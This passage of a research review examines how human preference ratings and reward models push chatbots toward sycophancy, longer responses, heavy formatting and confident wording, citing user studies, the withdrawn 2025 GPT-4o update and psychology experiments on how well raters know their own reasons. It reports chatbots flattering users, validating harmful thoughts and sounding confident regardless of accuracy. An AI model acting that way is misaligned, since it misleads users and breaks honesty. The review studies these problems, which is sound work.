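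The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral response, so the difference in ratings could come from disliking criticism as much as from liking praise. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot also condemned what the participant had done, whatever it was. Some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to rate it lower.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Of 500 people who talked to each chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. In another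 experiment, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel validated, but the two did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives. Agreement therefore appeals to people even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical.

More flattery does not always raise ratings further. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the default version had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version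 differed significantly from the default.

One explanation is that the default version was already sycophantic. In a separate test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, where neutrality would be 50%. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default ended up with the right one on 59.6% of questions, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But participants only discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, so their ratings don't show that they preferred inaccurate answers. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower for being blunt.

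*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) supports the idea that people like agreement only up to a point. Participants judged responses to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative responses than for critical ones, but fell when the flattery became heavy. The same person can thus prefer agreement and dislike obvious flattery.

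### What people say about agreement

People who like a sycophantic response seldom call it sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot had supported them as when it had criticized them. A researcher relying on these comments would conclude that people value objectivity, but could not tell which chatbot was flattering the participants.

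The participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study came closer to naming what attracted them. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. It is reasonable to want to feel understood when discussing a personal problem, but this preference may have drawbacks that don't show up in immediate ratings. In a three-week experiment by the same researchers, people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful, yet reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions than people assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

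People can perceive sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answered questions designed to measure it, and the average scores of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. However, the chatbots were designed to differ, and the questions drew attention to the difference. Someone asked only whether a response was good may never consider whether it was sycophantic.

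Some people do complain about sycophancy without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the user discussions it covered, often because the chatbot had validated harmful thoughts or bad decisions. Such complaints were much rarer among the voice-assistant users and the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators, although the figures have very different denominators. People may also complain more when they see how sycophancy affects someone else.

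### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

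OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a candid response scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower on the thumbs signal. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the candid response scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering response scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

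User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests were generally good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

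This is the clearest public example of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also points out that a thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, so discarding user feedback would lose that information.

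### Length and formatting

Concern about length goes back to the first public datasets for training chatbots on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied three settings for this kind of training and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, which reproduced most of the improvement over the untrained starting model, as judged by a language model. The longer responses may really have been better, the judge may have had the same bias as the reward model, or both. The researchers traced most of the problem to reward models, which picked up length patterns in the preference data too easily.

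The models in that study are old, but the more recent training on HelpSteer3-Preference also made a chatbot's responses much longer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reward models more directly. It covered five qualities: length, structure such as lists, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one, it used pairs of responses in which one had much more of the quality and the rest of the content was as similar as possible. Reward models preferred the response with more of the quality in over 60% of cases and disagreed with people's preferences in about 40%.

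In preference data, the five qualities correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The researchers then trained reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated response was the wrong choice. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering the models' overall scores on RewardBench. The remaining disagreement is large, so these biases are either hard to remove or only part of the reason that reward models and people differ.

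LMArena deals with length and formatting by adjusting its rankings instead of its votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) introduced the method in *Does Style Matter?*. The standard ranking is a Bradley–Terry model with one score for each chatbot. The adjusted version adds terms for style:

P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄).

The four values of s compare the two responses' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each comparison starts as a difference divided by a total, so responses of 600 and 200 words would give (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5. The model estimates the effects of style (γ) and the chatbots' scores (r) together, so a chatbot no longer gets credit for votes that its style would predict.

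Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the method cannot separate padding from useful detail, so a chatbot whose responses are longer because they contain more useful information loses some of the credit it deserves.

### Why people reward long responses and complain about them

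Wordiness was a common complaint among voice-assistant users, yet preference data often favor longer responses. These findings are compatible for several reasons.

Longer responses often contain something useful, such as an extra example or a warning. Annotators may then call a response informative, a very common remark in HelpSteer2-Preference, without mentioning its length. Counting complaints that responses are "wordy" therefore misses the cases where annotators liked the length and called it "detailed".

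A complaint also measures a response against what the user wanted, whereas a choice only compares the responses on offer. Suppose a user wants about 200 words and has to choose between a thin response of 50 words and a thorough one of 400. The user may pick the longer one and still sincerely complain that it is too long. A reward model trained on this choice gets evidence that 400 words are better than 50, but no evidence about 200.

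People's tastes also differ. In MultiPref, for example, they disagreed about length. People who want short responses can make many complaints even when a majority who want detail determine the average choice.

Finally, training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. Suppose a reward model learns to add 0.2 points for every additional 100 words. Between two otherwise equal responses that differ by 100 words, it predicts that raters will choose the longer one only 55% of the time. But training on this score rewards a chatbot for choosing the longer one every time. Adding 1,000 words earns the chatbot 2 points, as much as an improvement that raters would prefer 88% of the time. The preference data may contain few pairs that differ this much in length, so it may not show whether people want the additional 1,000 words.

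Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was correct, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Raters influenced in this way would say that the answer seemed right, without mentioning its length.

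Experimenters have studied formatting less. Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests suggest that reward models overvalue lists, but evidence about people comes mostly from statistical studies, such as one by Movva and colleagues in which LMArena users favored Markdown. Formatting can also be useful, since a numbered list is easier to follow while cooking or installing software. An experiment that presented the same sentences as a list and as paragraphs would show whether raters prefer one. To tell whether that preference was a bias, it would also have to measure how quickly and accurately people used the information.

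### Confident wording and missed errors

People who cannot easily check a response may take a confident tone as a sign that it is correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by secretly adding instructions that told models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Other instructions called for simple or complex language. The models summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do things.

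The researchers collected 1,500 responses and used a separate group of crowdworkers for each kind of judgment, so that one judgment would not influence another. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The instructions might have changed the number of real errors, so the researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

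Crowdworkers missed factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt that the researchers caught, and they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary responses, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers suggest that cautious responses were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Responses in complex language also contained fewer factual errors according to the researchers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly differed from those for ordinary responses.

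Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may simply seem more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main error analysis and report that including them didn't change the conclusions much. The people who checked for real errors were also the ones testing the hypothesis, which is a weakness of the checks.

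An earlier part of the study suggests why tone could influence judgments of accuracy. Crowdworkers sometimes saw a response that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither quality depends on the prompt. They apparently let a general impression affect their answers to specific questions. The study also estimated that, of all the error types, refusals lowered the overall rating the most and factual errors lowered it much less.

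The evidence that training increases assertiveness was preliminary in 2023. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality ratings, but the models differed in many other ways. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly and found that they gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whether or not the response was good. Training on such scores would teach a chatbot to express confidence regardless of how likely it is to be right.

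Raters do complain about confidence when they dislike it, as in the PARETO comments that an answer was overconfident about contested claims. But a rater has to suspect that the confidence is unjustified to make this complaint, and one who is persuaded by it will probably praise the answer's accuracy instead.

Trusting a confident tone can still be sensible. Suppose a chatbot's confident answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged ones 60%. If a rater compares a confident answer with a hedged one and only one is right, it would be the confident one 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 73% of the time. A rater who can't check the facts would therefore do well to choose the confident answer. But if training then makes every answer sound confident, raters can no longer use tone to tell right answers from wrong ones.

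### Designs that separate style from quality

Agreement, detail and confidence often accompany quality, so a preference for them is a bias only if it persists between responses of equal quality. The main methods for testing this have different weaknesses.

| Method | Example | What it controls | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for style statistically | LMArena | Measured length and formatting | Accuracy and usefulness |
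| Rewrite a response to exaggerate one quality | Bharadwaj and colleagues | The prompt and most of the content | Information lost or added in rewriting |
| Give models hidden instructions and check for errors | Hosking and colleagues | The tasks and models; real errors are measured | Length and number of claims |
| Vary agreement and warmth independently | Cheng and colleagues | Warmth of the wording | Whether the verdict is correct |
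| Sort prompts by whether the user is right | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Validity of the user's claim | Length, style and the model that wrote the response |

A stronger test of agreement would also vary whether the user is right. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the users were always wrong, so a rater who chose the sycophantic response might have enjoyed the agreement or missed the error. Researchers could add prompts in which the user is right and the disagreeing response is false. Suppose raters chose the agreeing response 85% of the time when the user was right and 40% when the user was wrong. If they cared only about truth, and were equally good at recognizing it in both cases, the two figures would add up to 100%. A total of 125% would show that they favored agreement itself. The raters should include people who hold the beliefs in question, because those people press thumbs-up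 in a real product.

Researchers could test confidence the same way, by writing confident and cautious versions, equal in length, of both correct and incorrect answers. If confident wording raised the ratings of both by the same amount, raters would be rewarding tone, but if it raised only the ratings of correct answers, they would be using their own knowledge. To test length, researchers would need one longer version of an answer that repeats the same facts and another that uses the extra words for new facts. If raters preferred only the version with new facts to the original, they would be rewarding detail, and a reward model that scored both longer versions higher would be adding a bias that its raters did not have.

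## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

Experiments can show that length, agreement or tone changes how people judge a response, but a rater influenced by one of these may sincerely give another reason. Psychologists have studied such mismatches since the 1970s by influencing people's choices in a known way and then asking them to explain those choices. Most of these experiments used things like stockings, faces or jam, but some recent ones use text, including AI responses.

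### Plausible reasons and actual influences

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Position also affected choices in a second study, in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

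People can also credit something that made no difference. In another experiment, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who had read the description, 86% said it increased the emotional impact, but average ratings of the impact were almost the same with and without it. A rater who says an example made an AI response more convincing could be wrong in the same way.

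Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by considering what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by remembering how they reached it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five facts, including the applicant's grades, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee. The women judged the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how much such facts would influence their own judgments. The table shows how strongly the women's reports correlated with the facts' actual effects and with these guesses.

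| Quality judged | Reports and actual effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were accurate about intelligence, where most people know which facts ought to matter, but so were the outsiders (0.98). Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the low ones are very imprecise. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of this experiment concluded that the women had some access to their own reasoning.

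Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking foolish. An influence that people overlooked may also have been only one of several causes, so the reasons they gave could have been real too.

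According to Dewey's review, *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, the 2023 book *Open Minded* by Ben Newell and David Shanks disputes much of the wider evidence for unconscious decision-making, partly because many findings fail to replicate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. For example, a shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed softer without knowing that its position made it seem so. Likewise, a rater could be right that a response seemed more accurate without knowing that its confident tone created that impression.

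### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Even counting later claims to have noticed something, they detected no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness."

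Participants' explanations for the swapped photographs were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features could not have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

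Politeness does not seem to explain the result, since the lead researcher told the British Psychological Society that later interviews confirmed the effect was real. The effect also occurs with taste and smell. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just sampled, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

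Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, and after some choices they explained why the selected response was better. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response instead of the selected one. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). The table shows what they wrote in all 200 cases.

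| Explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response shown in its place | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either one | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

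Still, of the 111 explanations that clearly described one of the responses, 69 (62%) described the one the participant had actually chosen. Many people therefore remembered something about their choice, or suspected a swap without reporting it. In a questionnaire afterward, nine people described the manipulation even though they had reported none of their swaps. Language models did most of the sorting, and a second review moved 13 explanations to other categories, so the percentages are approximate.

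Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original raters only 56.1% of the time. People might notice more swaps if one response were clearly better. Participants also had to write something and could no longer see both responses, whereas many annotators can still see both.

Wu argues that choice blindness threatens the data used to train reward models. The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices, because ordinary annotation software records what the rater clicked without swapping it. An explanation can be fluent, detailed and confident and still have nothing to do with the choice, so researchers cannot use those qualities to identify accurate explanations. However, the experiment does not show that people usually invent their reasons.

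### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking for reasons can also change what people prefer. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 female students rated five posters and picked one to take home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope. Before rating them, about half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others answered questions about their studies and career plans.

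Of the 21 students who had not analyzed their reasons, 20 (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had. When the researchers telephoned them an average of 25 days later, those who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by about half a standard deviation.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people focus on whatever is easiest to put into words. Someone who loves a Monet may find it easier to say that haystacks are boring, and then adopt the opinion this reason implies. Later, the original feeling returns. This is most likely when people know little about the subject. In an earlier study, analyzing their reasons changed people's political attitudes only if they were less knowledgeable about politics.

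Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found a similar effect among 49 students who tasted strawberry jams. Those who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. But disagreeing with experts about jam is not necessarily a mistake, so the poster study measured satisfaction instead.

The poster study was small, and the 31-point difference in choices has a margin of error of about 22 points. Thinking about reasons may also have brought new considerations to mind. If so, the changed preferences would not show that people had been unaware of their original reasons.

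The effect matters for preference data because annotators often have to explain their choices. If they explain before choosing, they may give too much weight to qualities that are easy to describe, such as a missing example, and too little to how well the response reads. Even annotators who explain afterward, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference, may look for reasons while choosing if they know they will have to give them. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning raters to explain before choosing, after choosing or not at all. If the first group chose differently, asking for reasons would have changed the preferences that researchers were trying to explain.

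### What annotators read before choosing

Recording what people read provides evidence that doesn't depend on their explanations. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of AI responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, with three people judging each pair. Software blurred the text except around the mouse cursor and recorded which words each person uncovered and for how long. After each choice, participants ticked one reason: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

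Annotators reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the response they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. When they reread anything, they usually returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check, which would mean people tend to confirm the strengths of their choice rather than the faults of the alternative. The order of reading alone can't show whether annotators had already formed a preference.

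Annotators also skipped more words in rejected responses (21.7 on average) than in chosen ones (15.6), especially toward the end. A rater might therefore complain that a response left out a warning because they hadn't read the last paragraph, where it appeared. A rater who ticked "more accurate" after reading half of each response could not have compared all the claims in the two responses.

Reading traces are therefore most useful for ruling out explanations, since the content of a sentence that a rater never uncovered cannot have influenced the choice. The response's length could have influenced it, because raters could see how long the blurred text was. The method is inexact because it did not count pauses of less than 0.16 seconds on a word, and people normally skip some short words when they read.

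A long pause is harder to interpret. One annotator, looking for ways to flavor beef patties, spent a long time on a claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the response that contained it. It's unclear from the trace whether the annotator found the phrase amusing or confusing, or whether it affected the choice at all.

Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). Going back and forth may be a sign that a rater was undecided, which a confident written reason would hide. But these are correlations, and difficult pairs could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement.

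De Langis and colleagues do not report whether the reasons people ticked matched what they had read. Such a comparison could show, for instance, whether people who ticked "more concise" had stopped reading the longer response early. The interface may also have changed how people read, since some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

### The effect of the supposed author

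Raters may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of these, such as science fiction and Cockney, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They then asked 556 people to compare pairs and choose the version that better matched the style. Some saw no author's name, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped. The researchers ran the same test on 13 language models.

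| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | Language models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People were 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-4's text when it was labeled as Queneau's than when it was labeled as GPT-4's. Queneau is a celebrated author, so some of this effect may be due to his reputation rather than to his being human. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on language models.

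The label's effect varied by style. In one exercise, the writer had to avoid the letter *e*. Queneau's English translator succeeded, while GPT-4 used the letter nine times. People chose GPT-4's version 39% of the time with correct labels and 18% when it was labeled as Queneau's. Each group had only about 30 people, so the drop could be due to chance, but most people in both groups chose the version that followed the rule. A label may influence readers less when they can find a fault in the text themselves.

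The human participants did not explain their choices, so the study shows that a label can change people's judgments but not how it changes their reasons. Raters who know that a chatbot wrote a response, as the PARETO participants did, might complain that it is generic or has an inappropriate tone partly because of that knowledge. Testing this would require people to explain their judgments of the same response under different labels.

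The language models did explain their choices. In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's texts with versions by various AI models, and swapping the labels reversed their choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. In 96% of those reversals, at least one criterion that had favored one text now favored the other. One model praised the Cockney version's "deep commitment" to the accent when the label was correct, while another called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when the label attributed it to an AI. These results give reason to distrust explanations from language-model judges, but they aren't evidence that people rationalize in the same way. In the first experiment, the label affected the models' choices 2.5 times as much as people's.

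### When to trust a stated reason

A list of reasons can accurately record what raters say and still be a poor account of what caused their choices. It will probably understate influences that seem like bad reasons, such as response order, and overstate respectable ones, such as accuracy. Categorizing the comments carefully can't correct this, because the error is in the comments.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. All these conditions hold when a user asks for a recipe and gets a refusal, but not when someone prefers the longer, friendlier and more confident of two good responses. Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped with time, as memory fades. This favors asking people for their reasons immediately rather than having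 them look back through a month of chats, as Kim and colleagues did.

Experts can also be fairly accurate about their reasons when they have learned explicit rules. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to different indicators. The stated weights at least partly matched those inferred from their decisions, perhaps because the experts remembered what they were taught. Trained annotators may be similarly accurate, but they may also report a rule they didn't follow.

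Specific reasons are more useful than broad ones. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so even a rater who uses the word sincerely and consistently may not tell researchers which quality to improve. Complaints such as "the code doesn't run" or "it gives the wrong year" are much less ambiguous, and someone else can check them. Researchers should be more cautious about broad praise for accuracy, because Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording can hide errors.

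Researchers can also test whether raters' explanations contain anything an outsider could not guess. They could tell people how two responses differ, without showing them the responses, and ask which difference would matter most to a rater. If these guesses matched the inferred features as often as raters' own explanations did in Community Alignment, the explanations might reflect common beliefs about good responses rather than knowledge of a particular choice. The explanations could still be correct, as the reports about the job applicant's intelligence were.

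Even a fault that is easy to verify may not be the reason for a choice. Suppose a response wins only 30% of comparisons, and raters say they rejected it because it gives the wrong year. Researchers could correct the year, change nothing else and show the pair to new raters. If the response then won 50% of the time, the error had affected the earlier choices. If it still won only 30%, the year was wrong, but raters had rejected the response for another reason.
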